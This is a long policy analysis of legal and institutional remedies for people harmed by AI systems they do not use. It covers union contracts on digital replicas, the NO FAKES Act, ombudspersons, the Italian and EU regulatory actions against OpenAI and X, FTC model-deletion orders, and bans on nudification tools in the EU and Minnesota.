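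Under the commercials contract, an advertiser that uses a synthetic performer in a commercial with an on-camera human actor must pay one and a half session fees for the synthetic performer, plus pension and health contributions (DLA Piper, 2025). The film and television contract requires studios to notify the union and bargain before using a synthetic performer. Studios also state that they do not intend to use one in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" compared with both a human actor and a replica. If a studio breaks these commitments, the union can seek damages in arbitration that may exceed what a human actor would have earned. However, "significant additional value" is vague, and much will depend on how the first arbitrators interpret it.

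### What a strike adds

A strike works by stopping production, so a studio that could carry on with replicas of the strikers would lose less from it. In an invented example, a studio loses $2 million for each day without filming, and meeting the union's demands would cost $70 million. A 50-day strike would cost the studio $100 million, so it would do better to give in. If replicas let it complete 60 per cent of the work, the strike would cost $40 million, less than the union's demands, so the studio could afford to wait.

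The 2026 contract bars studios from using a performer's replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work. This protects the union's leverage on every other subject, including pay and pensions. The clause does not stop changes that need no consent. It also covers only replicas, so a studio might still try using synthetic performers.

The contract usually lasts three years, but the studios asked for four. Union contracts normally prohibit strikes over their terms until they expire, so SAG-AFTRA may have to wait until 2030 to put serious pressure on the studios over AI uses that nobody foresaw in 2026.

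### Whether the contract reaches AI developers

The contract binds the studios that hire performers. An AI developer that has not signed it has no obligations under it to those performers, even if its model can imitate them.

Some developers could become bound by the rules when they acquire a replica. A studio that transfers a replica to another company remains responsible for how that company treats it, unless the union approves the new owner's finances and the new owner promises in writing to follow the rules, including the performers' right to arbitration. A developer that wanted to buy a studio's collection of replicas would probably have to make that promise, because the studio would not want to remain responsible for the developer's conduct.

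The clause on training data is much weaker. If a studio is paid to license performances to an outside company for training a commercial AI system that the public can use, the studio must notify the union and, if asked, meet to discuss the licence and any payment. The union cannot veto the licence or insist on a share. The clause does not apply when a studio trains its own model or licenses the footage to an affiliated company.

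The advertising contract goes further, requiring consent before anyone trains AI on a performer's data. In film and television, SAG-AFTRA had earlier told members that training was a complicated legal question before the courts, and that the union could return to the subject if the courts decided training requires consent. The studios usually own the copyright in their films, so without such a ruling the union has little leverage to demand more, short of a strike.

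### Sora and Bryan Cranston

In autumn 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2, an AI video generator, to invited users. Some of them made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent, and Cranston alerted SAG-AFTRA, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*. The union had no contract with OpenAI and could not call a strike against it, but it had the support of United Talent Agency, Creative Artists Agency and the Association of Talent Agents, whose clients and members include much of Hollywood.

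On 20 October all of them issued a joint statement with OpenAI. Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025) reproduces the statement and puts the release only two weeks earlier. OpenAI expressed regret and strengthened its safeguards. Its policy had always required people to opt in, so the main change was to make the software follow that policy.

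The opt-in rule covers all individuals, including people who have never had an agent. NPR (2025) reports that OpenAI also promised to block well-known characters from Sora's public feed and to remove existing videos that broke its policy. Cranston and his union helped win better protection for many people they did not represent.

Dead people cannot opt in to the use of their likenesses. According to Gutierrez (2025), OpenAI paused the use of Martin Luther King Jr.'s likeness after his daughter Bernice King objected to videos that users had made of him, which she called demeaning. The company maintained that such depictions involve free speech interests. King's family had to discover the videos and complain, which is much harder for the family of someone unknown.

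OpenAI probably gave way so quickly because the change required little of it and it wanted good relations with Hollywood. SAG-AFTRA can take a studio to arbitration for breaking its contract, but it has no collective agreement to enforce against OpenAI. The understanding also did not restrain other developers, and about ten weeks later Grok's users began using it to undress strangers in pictures.

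### A legal right in one's likeness

A legal right to control one's likeness would bind companies that have no agreement with a union. It would also strengthen the unions, because a studio could not avoid their terms by getting an unauthorised replica of an actor from an outside company. Some American states already recognise such rights, and the NO FAKES Act would create one nationwide.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026). Senator Ted Cruz alone blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (Raw Story, 2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors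 will have to start again.

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would let every individual authorise or refuse realistic digital copies of their voice or appearance. The person imitated could sue, as could anyone who has acquired the right to license that person's likeness, and a child's parents or guardians. A record company could also sue over a replica of a singer under exclusive contract. An advocacy group like Offlimits could not sue solely to protect the public.

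The bill would mostly restrain those who publish replicas. A website that made a good-faith effort to follow the bill's rules but still broke them would owe at least $25,000 for each fake work. One that made no such effort would owe $5,000 for each copy or showing, up to $750,000 per work. Courts could also grant injunctions. But a website would generally be liable for what its users post only after receiving a notice or court order, and it would not have to search for fakes.

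Developers of general-purpose tools would face much less pressure. The bill makes the provider of a tool liable only if the tool is primarily designed to copy specific people without permission, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose. The developer of a general video generator would usually not be liable for what users publish, even if a simple filter could have prevented it. The bill would also override some future state laws on replicas in films, songs and other expressive works, so states might find it harder to make these developers liable.

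For living adults, the bill limits licences to ten years and requires a signed description of the intended uses. These limits prevent a young actor from selling the use of her face for life, but they do not apply if a collective agreement covers digital replicas. Union members would then have to rely on their union to negotiate limits at least as good.

Denmark's law is also unfinished. The government had planned for it to take effect in July 2026, according to EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service. In October the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, proposed a new bill that she hoped could take effect at the New Year. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that Stampe had found that someone had turned a picture of her into a video without her consent. The bill still needed parliament's approval, according to The News International's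 *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026).

The earlier Danish draft made it unlawful to publish a realistic imitation of a person without their consent until 50 years after their death. It protected foreigners as well as Danes. IP Helpdesk (2026), an EU advice service, notes an exception for satire, parody and social criticism, unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests.

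Anyone imitated in a video could report it to the platform. When the political parties agreed on the plan, the Danish culture ministry, Kulturministeriet, explained that the Danish digital services regulator or the European Commission could fine a platform that ignored the report. Victims could seek damages only under Denmark's ordinary civil rules, according to Stones Law. The ministry also warned that a video removed in Denmark might remain visible in other countries. Like the American bill, the plan does more to get fakes taken down than to make developers prevent them.

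### People without a union

Most people whose data trains AI have no employer to strike against and no one to negotiate for them. One proposal is a data trust, in which people place their rights over their data with a trustee who has a legal duty to act in their interests. The trustee could negotiate with developers, refuse some uses and sue developers that broke the terms. The legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence proposed in 2019 that people be able to choose between many trusts with different terms.

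In a data cooperative, the members govern the organisation that manages their data. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative for health data, lets people decide which research projects may use their records. A cooperative is more directly accountable than a trust because its members can vote out its leaders, but this depends on members participating. The NO FAKES Act could give either a cooperative or a trust something new to bargain with. People could license their likenesses to the organisation, which could then sue as a right holder.

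A data strike puts pressure on a company by withholding or deleting data together. The difficulty is that one person's data is worth almost nothing to a developer that has everyone else's. Suppose a model's error is proportional to

D^(−0.1)

where D is the amount of training data. This is close to what OpenAI researchers measured for language models in 2020. If one person in 100 million withdraws an average share of the data, the error rises by about one part in a billion. If 10 per cent of them withdraw, it rises by about 1 per cent, and if half of them do, by about 7 per cent. The developer can then make up for much of the loss by finding other data or improving its methods.

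An actor has much more bargaining power when a studio wants a replica of that particular actor, because nobody else's face will do. Synthetic performers threaten this advantage by giving the studio a substitute, which explains why the union bargained so hard over them. People who withhold ordinary photographs or posts have no contract that makes replacing them expensive.

Data strikes may work better against companies that continually need new data from their own customers. In 2019, Nicholas Vincent, Brent Hecht and Shilad Sen simulated strikes against recommendation systems and concluded that they could be effective. But those strikers were users who could stop supplying ratings, whereas non-users often cannot withhold their data because a company or another person already has a copy.

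In May 2024, some contributors to Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, deleted or altered their answers to protest the site's agreement to supply data to OpenAI. Stack Overflow suspended some of the protesters' accounts and restored the answers, which it could do because contributors had given it a lasting licence to everything they posted.

Withholding is more likely to work when a small group holds data that a developer cannot easily get elsewhere, such as recordings of a language with few speakers or the records of patients with a rare disease. Such a group can set conditions before handing anything over. Withholding does not protect people like the students at Westfield High School, whose classmates already had the few ordinary photographs they needed to make the fake nudes.

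## Ombudspersons for people harmed by AI

A student whose classmates make fake nude images of her has no data worth withholding and probably can't afford a lawsuit. An ombudsperson would investigate her complaint for free. Ombudspersons are independent officials who can usually recommend remedies but not impose them. Sweden created the first such office in 1809, and many countries now have at least one, usually for complaints about government. Legislators have begun to adapt the model to AI, and Meta has built something similar for its social networks. But no such ombudsperson seems to have authority to investigate how a developer built or released a model.

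### How an ombudsperson works

A parliament usually appoints the ombudsperson for a fixed term, so ministers cannot easily dismiss someone who investigates their departments. People can complain without a lawyer, though they must normally complain to the public body first. During an inquiry, the ombudsperson's staff can read the body's files and question its officials. The ombudsperson may then propose a remedy, such as an apology, a fresh decision or a new procedure. If the body refuses, the ombudsperson can publish a critical report and take it to parliament.

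Many ombudspersons can also start an inquiry on their own initiative. In 2025 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates EU institutions, examined how 15 EU agencies handle staff moves to private companies. Seven had rules on managing conflicts of interest, and four checked whether former staff followed restrictions on their later work, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* (2026). Someone with a complaint about one agency would have had little chance of discovering this pattern. Anjinho then published guidelines for all the agencies.

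The ombudsperson model suits non-users because they can complain without a contract, an account or proof of financial loss, and without giving up any legal claims. A recommendation to change a procedure can also protect people who never complained.

### A complaint about a waiting list

Ireland's Ombudsman for Children's Office (OCO) investigates complaints about public bodies, schools and voluntary hospitals (OCO, *General Scheme of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, 2026). Suppose an Irish public body uses an American company's AI software to rank children waiting for speech therapy, and the software wrongly puts a six-year-old near the bottom of the list. Her father knows only that she has waited 14 months.

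He can complain about the delay without knowing that software caused it, because the OCO's investigators may find the ranking in the files. This is an advantage over a lawsuit, in which he would have to say what went wrong. But he must suspect that something did, so a family that waited five months instead of three would probably never complain.

Complaints can be rare even when the law requires companies to disclose their use of AI. New York City employers must tell job candidates when they use automated hiring tools. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports that state auditors found the responsible city department had received only two complaints about these tools, although the auditors identified at least 17 potential violations among the companies they examined.

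The father's complaint may stall again when the OCO tries to find out why the software ranked his daughter so low. The public body can hand over its contract and her score, but it may not have the training data or understand how the model works. The software company is private and abroad, so the OCO cannot make it explain the ranking. The OCO can still criticise the public body for buying software it does not understand.

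Finally, if the OCO recommends that staff reassess all the children by hand, the public body may refuse because of the cost. Or it may reassess only this girl, much as Arkansas made exceptions for the people who sued over its home-care algorithm. Even if the body stops using the software, the company can keep selling it elsewhere.

Whether the company repairs the software will depend on how many customers it stands to lose. Suppose each customer pays €200,000 a year and the repair would cost €1 million. Losing one customer for two years costs the company €400,000, so it leaves the software alone. If the OCO publishes its findings and five customers leave for two years, the company loses €2 million, which is more than the repair would have cost. An ombudsperson can put pressure on a developer through the public bodies that buy from it, but this does not help the student in the fake picture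 if her classmates used a free app that no public body pays for.

### From a Berkeley proposal to New York City

*AI's Redress Problem* (Ogunleye, 2022), a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, recommended ways for people harmed by AI to obtain redress. One was an ombudsman who would act as an "independent arbiter" of complaints and keep a public record of AI incidents, according to Route Fifty's *Make AI accountable by adding redress tools, researchers say*. The record would help regulators notice trends and developers learn from each other's mistakes. The paper also found that civil society organisations' own research had uncovered most of the harmful AI systems discovered in recent years. This supports keeping a public record but suggests that an ombudsman who waits for complaints would miss many harmful systems.

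In November 2025 the New York City Council voted 48 to 0 to pass legislation for an Office of Algorithmic Accountability with some of these functions, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024). The office is supposed to assess city agencies' algorithmic tools before they use them, receive complaints from the public and take corrective action. The power to correct a tool would make it stronger than an ordinary ombudsperson, but it would cover only the city's own use of AI.

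The city was supposed to open the office by June 2026. City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reported that in July there was no sign that the office existed, although the budget included $1.4 million for six employees. By the end of August the city had announced nothing more about the office's work. A state audit also found that the city still had no formal process for public concerns about its AI systems, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026).

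Council member Julie Won introduced a separate bill covering businesses on 20 May 2026. intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026) describes an office of AI oversight within the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. People could complain through an online portal if they believed a use of AI had broken the consumer protection laws the department enforces. The office could recommend enforcement to the department's commissioner or the city's lawyers, or refer the complaint to another agency, but it could not impose penalties.

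The commissioner would appoint the office's director, who would therefore be less independent than a classic ombudsperson. But the director's recommendations would go straight to an official who can act on them. The bigger problem for non-users is that the office would only handle consumer protection. A woman whose face appears in a fake picture has bought nothing, so the office might refer her elsewhere.

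Won's bill was still in committee in June and does not seem to have advanced since. The Council held a hearing on AI on 5 October, and Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, submitted testimony for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, on ten bills that did not include Won's. The Chamber opposed both letting individuals sue AI companies and paying rewards to whistleblowers, and preferred "collaborative compliance" between government and business. An office that can only make recommendations would probably worry the Chamber less than either measure, which is some evidence that the office would have little leverage.

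### Access to documents under the EU AI Act

Article 77 of the EU's AI Act helps public bodies that already protect fundamental rights to obtain documents about AI systems. Ireland designated the OCO as one of these bodies in November 2024. These bodies could originally request the documents that companies and authorities keep under the Act, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. Under the new wording of *Article 77*, they obtain the documents from the market surveillance authority, a regulator that checks AI systems on the market, and they must need the documents for their existing work.

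EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, objects that dealing with another authority may cause delay and weaken independent oversight, especially when police or migration authorities use the system. The amendment leaves intact any powers the bodies have under other laws, so the OCO can still examine a school's files directly. The objection is stronger for software companies, because the OCO has no such power over them.

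The original wording of *Article 77* (2024) lets the body ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test if the documents do not settle whether a high-risk system has violated someone's rights. This could be very useful to an ombudsperson with no engineers. In the waiting-list case, the authority could run the software on hundreds of invented children who differ only in disability or home address and see whether their rankings change. But the Act's confidentiality rules would apply to what the OCO obtained and might limit what it could publish, and publicity is an ombudsperson's main means of pressure.

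The father might also have to wait years for the documents. The July amendment postponed the main duties for many high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. EDRi warns that systems already on the market by then may be exempt from those duties unless developers substantially modify the systems. For systems that public authorities use, the deadline is 2 August 2030. If the waiting-list software is one of these, the girl will be ten before the duties apply.

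In April 2026 the OCO asked Irish legislators for more money and access to technical experts for its new role. It also wanted regulators to notify it of serious AI incidents within a fixed time. These requests suggest that a right to documents is of little use to an office that does not learn about incidents or have anyone to interpret the files. The OCO also recommended a child-friendly complaints procedure, but only for children "who are users of AI technologies". Read literally, that wording would exclude the girl on the waiting list and the student in the fake picture.

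### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, set up its Oversight Board in 2020 to review its decisions about posts. Meta funds the Board through a separate trust to give its members some independence. After Meta rejects a complaint, an account holder can ask the Board to restore their own post or remove someone else's. Meta can also refer cases to the Board. A woman without an account cannot appeal, even if the post is a fake nude of her, and has to hope that a user will.

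The Board chooses which cases to hear. Meta must follow the Board's ruling on a particular post unless doing so could break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's general rules. Meta may reject these recommendations but has promised to respond to them publicly within 60 days.

In July 2024 the Board decided two cases about AI-generated nude images of famous women, one from India and one from the United States. An Instagram user had reported the Indian woman's picture as pornography. Meta automatically closed the report because nobody had reviewed it within 48 hours, and it also automatically closed the user's appeal. It removed the picture only after the Board took up the case. Meta later disabled the account that had posted the picture and added the picture to a database it uses to find and remove copies.

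The American woman's picture was already in the database, and Meta said it had relied on press reports in adding it. The Board found this worrying because most victims of sexual deepfakes are not famous. Without press coverage, they have to search for every copy and report it themselves.

The Board also rejected the idea of leaving such pictures up with a label, because the woman is harmed even if every viewer knows the picture is fake. At the time, Meta's rules banned "derogatory sexualized photoshop", and the Board recommended banning non-consensual sexual images made with any tool. It also wanted Meta to treat signs that AI had made or altered a picture as evidence that the person in it had not consented.

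Such a rule would protect women who have never joined Instagram, because it depends on what the picture shows. But it would apply only to what people post. The Board's cases were about whether to keep or remove pictures, not how to design the software that made them, so they gave the toolmakers no reason to add a filter.

### The gap where developers are

| Body | What it can investigate | Who can complain | Strongest response |
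|---|---|---|---|
| European Ombudsman | EU institutions and agencies | People and organisations in the EU | Report to the European Parliament |
| Ireland's Ombudsman for Children | Public bodies, schools and voluntary hospitals | Children, or adults on their behalf | Recommendation and public report |
| New York's Office of Algorithmic Accountability (not known to have opened) | City agencies' algorithmic tools | The public | Corrective action on a city tool |
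| New York's office of AI oversight (proposed) | AI use that may breach consumer protection laws | The public | Recommendation to enforce the law |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta's decisions about posts | Account holders and Meta | Binding decision on a post |

The proposed New York office would come closest to covering developers, but only if they broke consumer protection law. The European Commission supervises the developers of the largest models. If it ignored a non-user's complaint about one of these developers, the non-user could complain to the European Ombudsman. The Ombudsman could then recommend that the Commission deal with the complaint, but could not investigate the developer. Similarly, although many technology companies have offices in Ireland, when Grok produced sexual images of children the OCO could only urge legislators to ban such tools.

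Some officials called ombudsmen have power over private companies. Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman can investigate a developer's use of personal data and order changes, so it is really a regulator. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service can make decisions that bind banks and insurers, mostly in disputes with their customers. The British service shows that legislators could create an ombudsperson for private AI companies, though they would have to open it to people who are not customers.

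Jumaane Williams, New York City's Public Advocate, is an elected official who acts as an ombudsman for city services. At a public hearing on 5 October, he asked representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google which safeguard they would resist most strongly, according to the New York City Public Advocate's *NYC PUBLIC ADVOCATE QUESTIONS A.I. INDUSTRY LEADERS ABOUT DANGERS AND SAFEGUARDS* (2026). The question was useful because the safeguard that companies most dislike may be the one that would change their behaviour most. But Williams was not investigating anyone's complaint and had no power to inspect the companies' files.

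### More complaints than an office can investigate

The European Ombudsman handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, 54 per cent more than the year before. The office attributed the rise partly to AI tools suggesting the Ombudsman to people looking for help with the EU administration. It has recruited an AI officer and set up a taskforce, partly to reduce complaints outside its mandate.

Inquiries rose by only 19 per cent, to 492. That works out to about 14 inquiries for every 100 complaints in 2025, down from about 18 in 2024. Many of the extra complaints may have concerned matters the office cannot investigate, so the drop does not prove that it neglected good ones. But staff have to read a complaint before rejecting it, and an ombudsperson for AI would probably receive many from people who merely suspected that a computer had treated them unfairly.

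Meta's Oversight Board, which works on a larger scale, received more than a million appeals in 2021 and published 20 decisions. The Board can justify deciding so few cases by choosing ones that raise common problems, but the other people who appealed benefit only if Meta applies those decisions to their cases too.

An office with six employees, as New York has budgeted for, would also have to choose which complaints to pursue. It could investigate a few thoroughly and use the rest to look for patterns. Fifty complaints about one hiring tool may reveal discrimination that no single applicant could prove, as long as the office records which tool each employer used.

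### How often institutions follow recommendations

EU institutions followed 89 per cent of the solutions that the European Ombudsman proposed during inquiries in 2025, and accepted 78 per cent of the suggestions for improvement it made at the end of inquiries. Meta's Oversight Board reported in December 2025 that the company had implemented 75 per cent of the Board's more than 300 recommendations. Judging by these figures, institutions usually do much of what an ombudsperson asks, even without being ordered to.

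Compliance rates do not measure how much the recommendations cost to follow. Some complaints to the European Ombudsman are about officials who failed to reply to a letter, and a reply costs so little that even mild embarrassment can exceed C in the formula for leverage. Retraining a model or removing a popular feature may cost millions, so a developer could follow nine cheap recommendations, reject one expensive one and still have a compliance rate of 90 per cent. An ombudsperson who wants a high compliance rate also has a reason to make less demanding recommendations.

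EU institutions also have to answer to the European Parliament, which can question their officials and helps set their budgets. A developer has no comparable body above it, so it can follow most of the advice it receives and still make its most important decisions without asking for any. In January 2025, for example, Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct and announced the end of its American fact-checking programme, and its Board later criticised it for acting hastily.

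Still, publicity can change developers' decisions. X restricted Grok's image editing before any court had ruled, and OpenAI strengthened Sora's safeguards after Bryan Cranston and his union complained. In both cases the harm was easy to understand and the company could reduce it quickly. Cranston was also famous. An ombudsperson could do the most good for people who aren't famous, by investigating their complaints and publishing evidence that journalists and politicians would take seriously.

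But the video that Offlimits got Grok to make in March showed that publicity had not fixed everything. An ombudsperson could have published the same video, but only the court could set a penalty for further violations.

Edwards and Cram (2026), in *A People-Centered Justice Approach to Implementing AI Governance*, recommend independent oversight bodies that can compel documents, pause systems under investigation and publish their findings. A body that can pause a system is closer to a regulator than an ombudsperson. The power to compel documents would fit the ombudsperson model better, and would be the most valuable addition for non-users. An ombudsperson could not impose sanctions, but could make them more likely by passing a developer's test results to a regulator or publishing them for use in court. Legislators would have to let the ombudsperson share that evidence, because confidentiality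 rules like those in the AI Act could otherwise prevent it.

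## Regulators that can order a system changed

Unlike ombudspersons, regulators can make a private company hand over documents, fine it, and order it to change or delete a system. In some industries, a company cannot start operating without a permit. Complaining to a regulator is normally free, but the regulator decides whether to investigate and what to demand.

### What Italy made OpenAI offer non-users

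On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. A second order on 11 April set the conditions for its return, several of which protected people who had never used ChatGPT. OpenAI had to explain publicly how it trained its models on personal data and give non-users an easy way to object. It also had to let people have false statements about themselves corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, and OpenAI opened an online objection form to everyone in Europe.

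The risk that other countries would copy Italy's order was a bigger threat to OpenAI than losing the Italian market. OpenAI had no EU office at the time, so each national authority could act against it independently. The Italian market was probably too small to explain such a quick response. OpenAI later described a €15 million fine as nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the relevant period, which implies revenue of about €750,000.

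The objection form had the usual weaknesses of an opt-out. It also asked non-users for prompts that had made ChatGPT mention them, so they first had to use the product or find someone who had.

The Garante imposed the €15 million fine in December 2024, partly because OpenAI had trained on personal data without an adequate legal basis. A court in Rome annulled it on appeal in March 2026. The emergency order had changed OpenAI's practices within a month, whereas the fine took 20 months to impose.

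### False statements about real people

The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate. In April 2024 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, complained to Austria's data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could hide it only by blocking all information about him.

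A second complaint, in March 2025, concerned a much worse error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill the third, and it also gave his real home town and the correct number of children. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the statement and adjust the model. ChatGPT had by then started searching the web for such answers and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model.

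Neither complaint seems to have produced a public decision. OpenAI has had an Irish subsidiary since February 2024, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission now leads most cross-border cases against it, and someone who complains in Norway may have to wait for the Irish regulator to act. Holmen found the error only because he used ChatGPT himself, and someone who never uses it is unlikely to learn what their employer reads about them there.

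### Deleting the model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has required companies in several settlements to delete data they should not have used and any models built from it, since a fine alone would let them keep the models.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. In December 2023 the FTC alleged that the system had produced thousands of false matches, and that staff had followed, searched or publicly accused innocent people, including an 11-year-old girl. Rite Aid did not tell shoppers about the system and discouraged employees from revealing it. Few shoppers could have sued over a system they didn't know about, so the FTC's power to demand records was essential.

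The settlement banned Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security. It also required the company to delete the pictures and any models or algorithms derived from them. But the companies that supplied its technology were not parties to the case.

Having to delete a model can cost a developer much more than a fine. In a hypothetical case, a developer could license data for $2 million but instead uses it without permission in a model that costs $100 million to train. A $2 million fine would cost the developer no more than the licence. If a regulator could order the model deleted, taking the data would have a higher expected cost than licensing it once the chance of an order exceeded 2 per cent.

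That chance may have fallen. The FTC does not seem to have ordered any AI developer to delete a model since January 2025. In December 2025 it also cancelled an order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool wrote customer reviews, saying the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The order had protected people who might read the fake reviews. They cannot revive it, because by law only the FTC can enforce this rule.

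### Europe's investigation of Grok

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. On 26 January 2026, about four weeks after people began using Grok to undress strangers in pictures, the European Commission opened an investigation into X. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation partly covers whether X sent the Commission a risk assessment before adding Grok's features to the platform. The duty to send an assessment first comes at the right time for people who might be impersonated, before anyone has made a picture of them, but X did not need the Commission's approval to add the features.

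The evidence against X is strong. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) finds that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes that Grok is either part of X or a related system that the reports should have covered, though X could argue that it is a separate service. More than ten months after it opened the investigation, the Commission does not seem to have announced any findings.

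DSA cases are often slow. The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 but did not reach preliminary findings on scam advertisements until 3 December 2026, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Some of the advertisements use AI to impersonate public figures. Meta can now read the file and reply before the Commission decides on a fine, which can reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. The DSA also allows interim orders in urgent cases, but the Commission does not seem to have issued one against Grok.

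The Commission does finish some cases. It fined X €120 million in late 2025, after a two-year investigation in which it criticised X's blue checkmarks as deceptive. In July 2026 it approved X's plan to comply, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). An investigation may also lead to changes before it ends. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened a case against X in January 2026 and was still deciding in October whether X had broken the law. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom had found users reaching pornography without verifying their age, and that X had since changed its systems to block them. This change mainly protects children who use X, not people whose pictures others alter.

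The DSA will soon apply more directly to a developer. In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine (*Gesetz über digitale Dienste*, 2026). The strictest duties start four months after designation and will require OpenAI to assess the risks ChatGPT poses to society, including to people who don't use it.

### The EU ban on nudification tools

Since 2 December 2026 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual or intimate pictures of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Developers may not offer a system in the EU without adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The EU rule goes further than the American NO FAKES Act, which would not cover most developers of general image tools. The maximum fine is €35 million or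 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online on the first day of the EU's ban. The tenth, governed by Estonian law, appeared to be gone. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, including over six million from the EU.

Mantzarlis writes in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (2026) that one day is too soon to judge the ban. He adds that a site is not illegal merely because people can reach it, since legality also depends on its safeguards, which outsiders can't verify. The Austrian Greens were less cautious about the same analysis, stating in *9 von 10 der größten Nudify-Plattformen trotz EU-Verbot weiter online* (Grüne, 2026) that none of the tested sites had effective safeguards. The party also complains that Austria had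 not yet named an authority to enforce the ban.

The EU's earlier rules left much of the work to victims. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, including 46 women, about one in six of the women members. These counts include leftover search results and pages that merely link a politician's biography to a nudification app. They also found manipulated sexual pictures still online for eight members, all women. The researchers criticise existing EU rules for acting only after the harm, relying on victims to find and report the pictures, and placing the strictest duties on large platforms although most of the harm is on small, often offshore sites.

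The ban addresses the first two problems, since a regulator can act against a tool before anyone knows whose picture it has altered. Small offshore sites remain difficult to regulate, because a fine of 7 per cent of turnover doesn't deter an operator nobody can find. Shultz and colleagues therefore want duties for app stores, payment providers, web hosts and the companies that register site names. The Commission has taken a step towards this by formally asking Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of these tools. Unlike the sites, these companies have offices in Europe and a lot of business there to lose.

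### Minnesota's ban and free speech

Minnesota passed a similar ban in May 2026 with only one vote against it, and it took effect on 1 August. It prohibits websites, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts that were not visible in the original photo. Stan (2026), in *xAI sues Minnesota over the first US ‘nudify’ ban*, reports that each violation carries a penalty of up to $500,000 and the money goes to services for victims of sexual assault and abuse. Victims can also sue for damages.

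xAI sued in the last week of July, and told the court that it would suspend features for Minnesota users because it feared fines. This suggests that the law had leverage over a release decision before the state had punished anyone. In September Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law, because xAI had waited too long and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. On 2 October the Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit blocked it while xAI appeals. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The law had been in force for 62 days.

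xAI argues that the law is an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech". American courts are suspicious of laws that restrict speech because of its content. The state usually has to show that it has a compelling reason and restricts no more speech than necessary. Minnesota's law punishes the company that supplies the tool, even if the user never shows the picture to anyone. The description in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) also mentions no exception for consent. If there is none, an artist could not use such a tool on a photograph of herself. With $500,000 at stake for each picture, a cautious company may switch off harmless features too.

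Minnesota answers that it is fighting a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material from products like Grok's image generator. Frank called the harm from nudification "undisputed" (quoted in MPR News, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*, 2026), though he considered the constitutional issues complex.

Earlier rulings partly support the state. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), Minnesota's supreme court upheld a law against sharing real intimate pictures without consent. In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit itself upheld the conviction of a man who had put a child's face on a pornographic picture, although it treated the picture as speech and required a compelling reason to punish it. Both defendants sent the pictures to someone, and neither case involved a toolmaker. Minnesota's case therefore seems strong for pictures of children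 and weaker for a picture of an adult that stays on the user's computer. The state can reply that sharing a picture takes seconds and that users are hard to trace, so the tool is the only practical place to stop the harm.

### Speed

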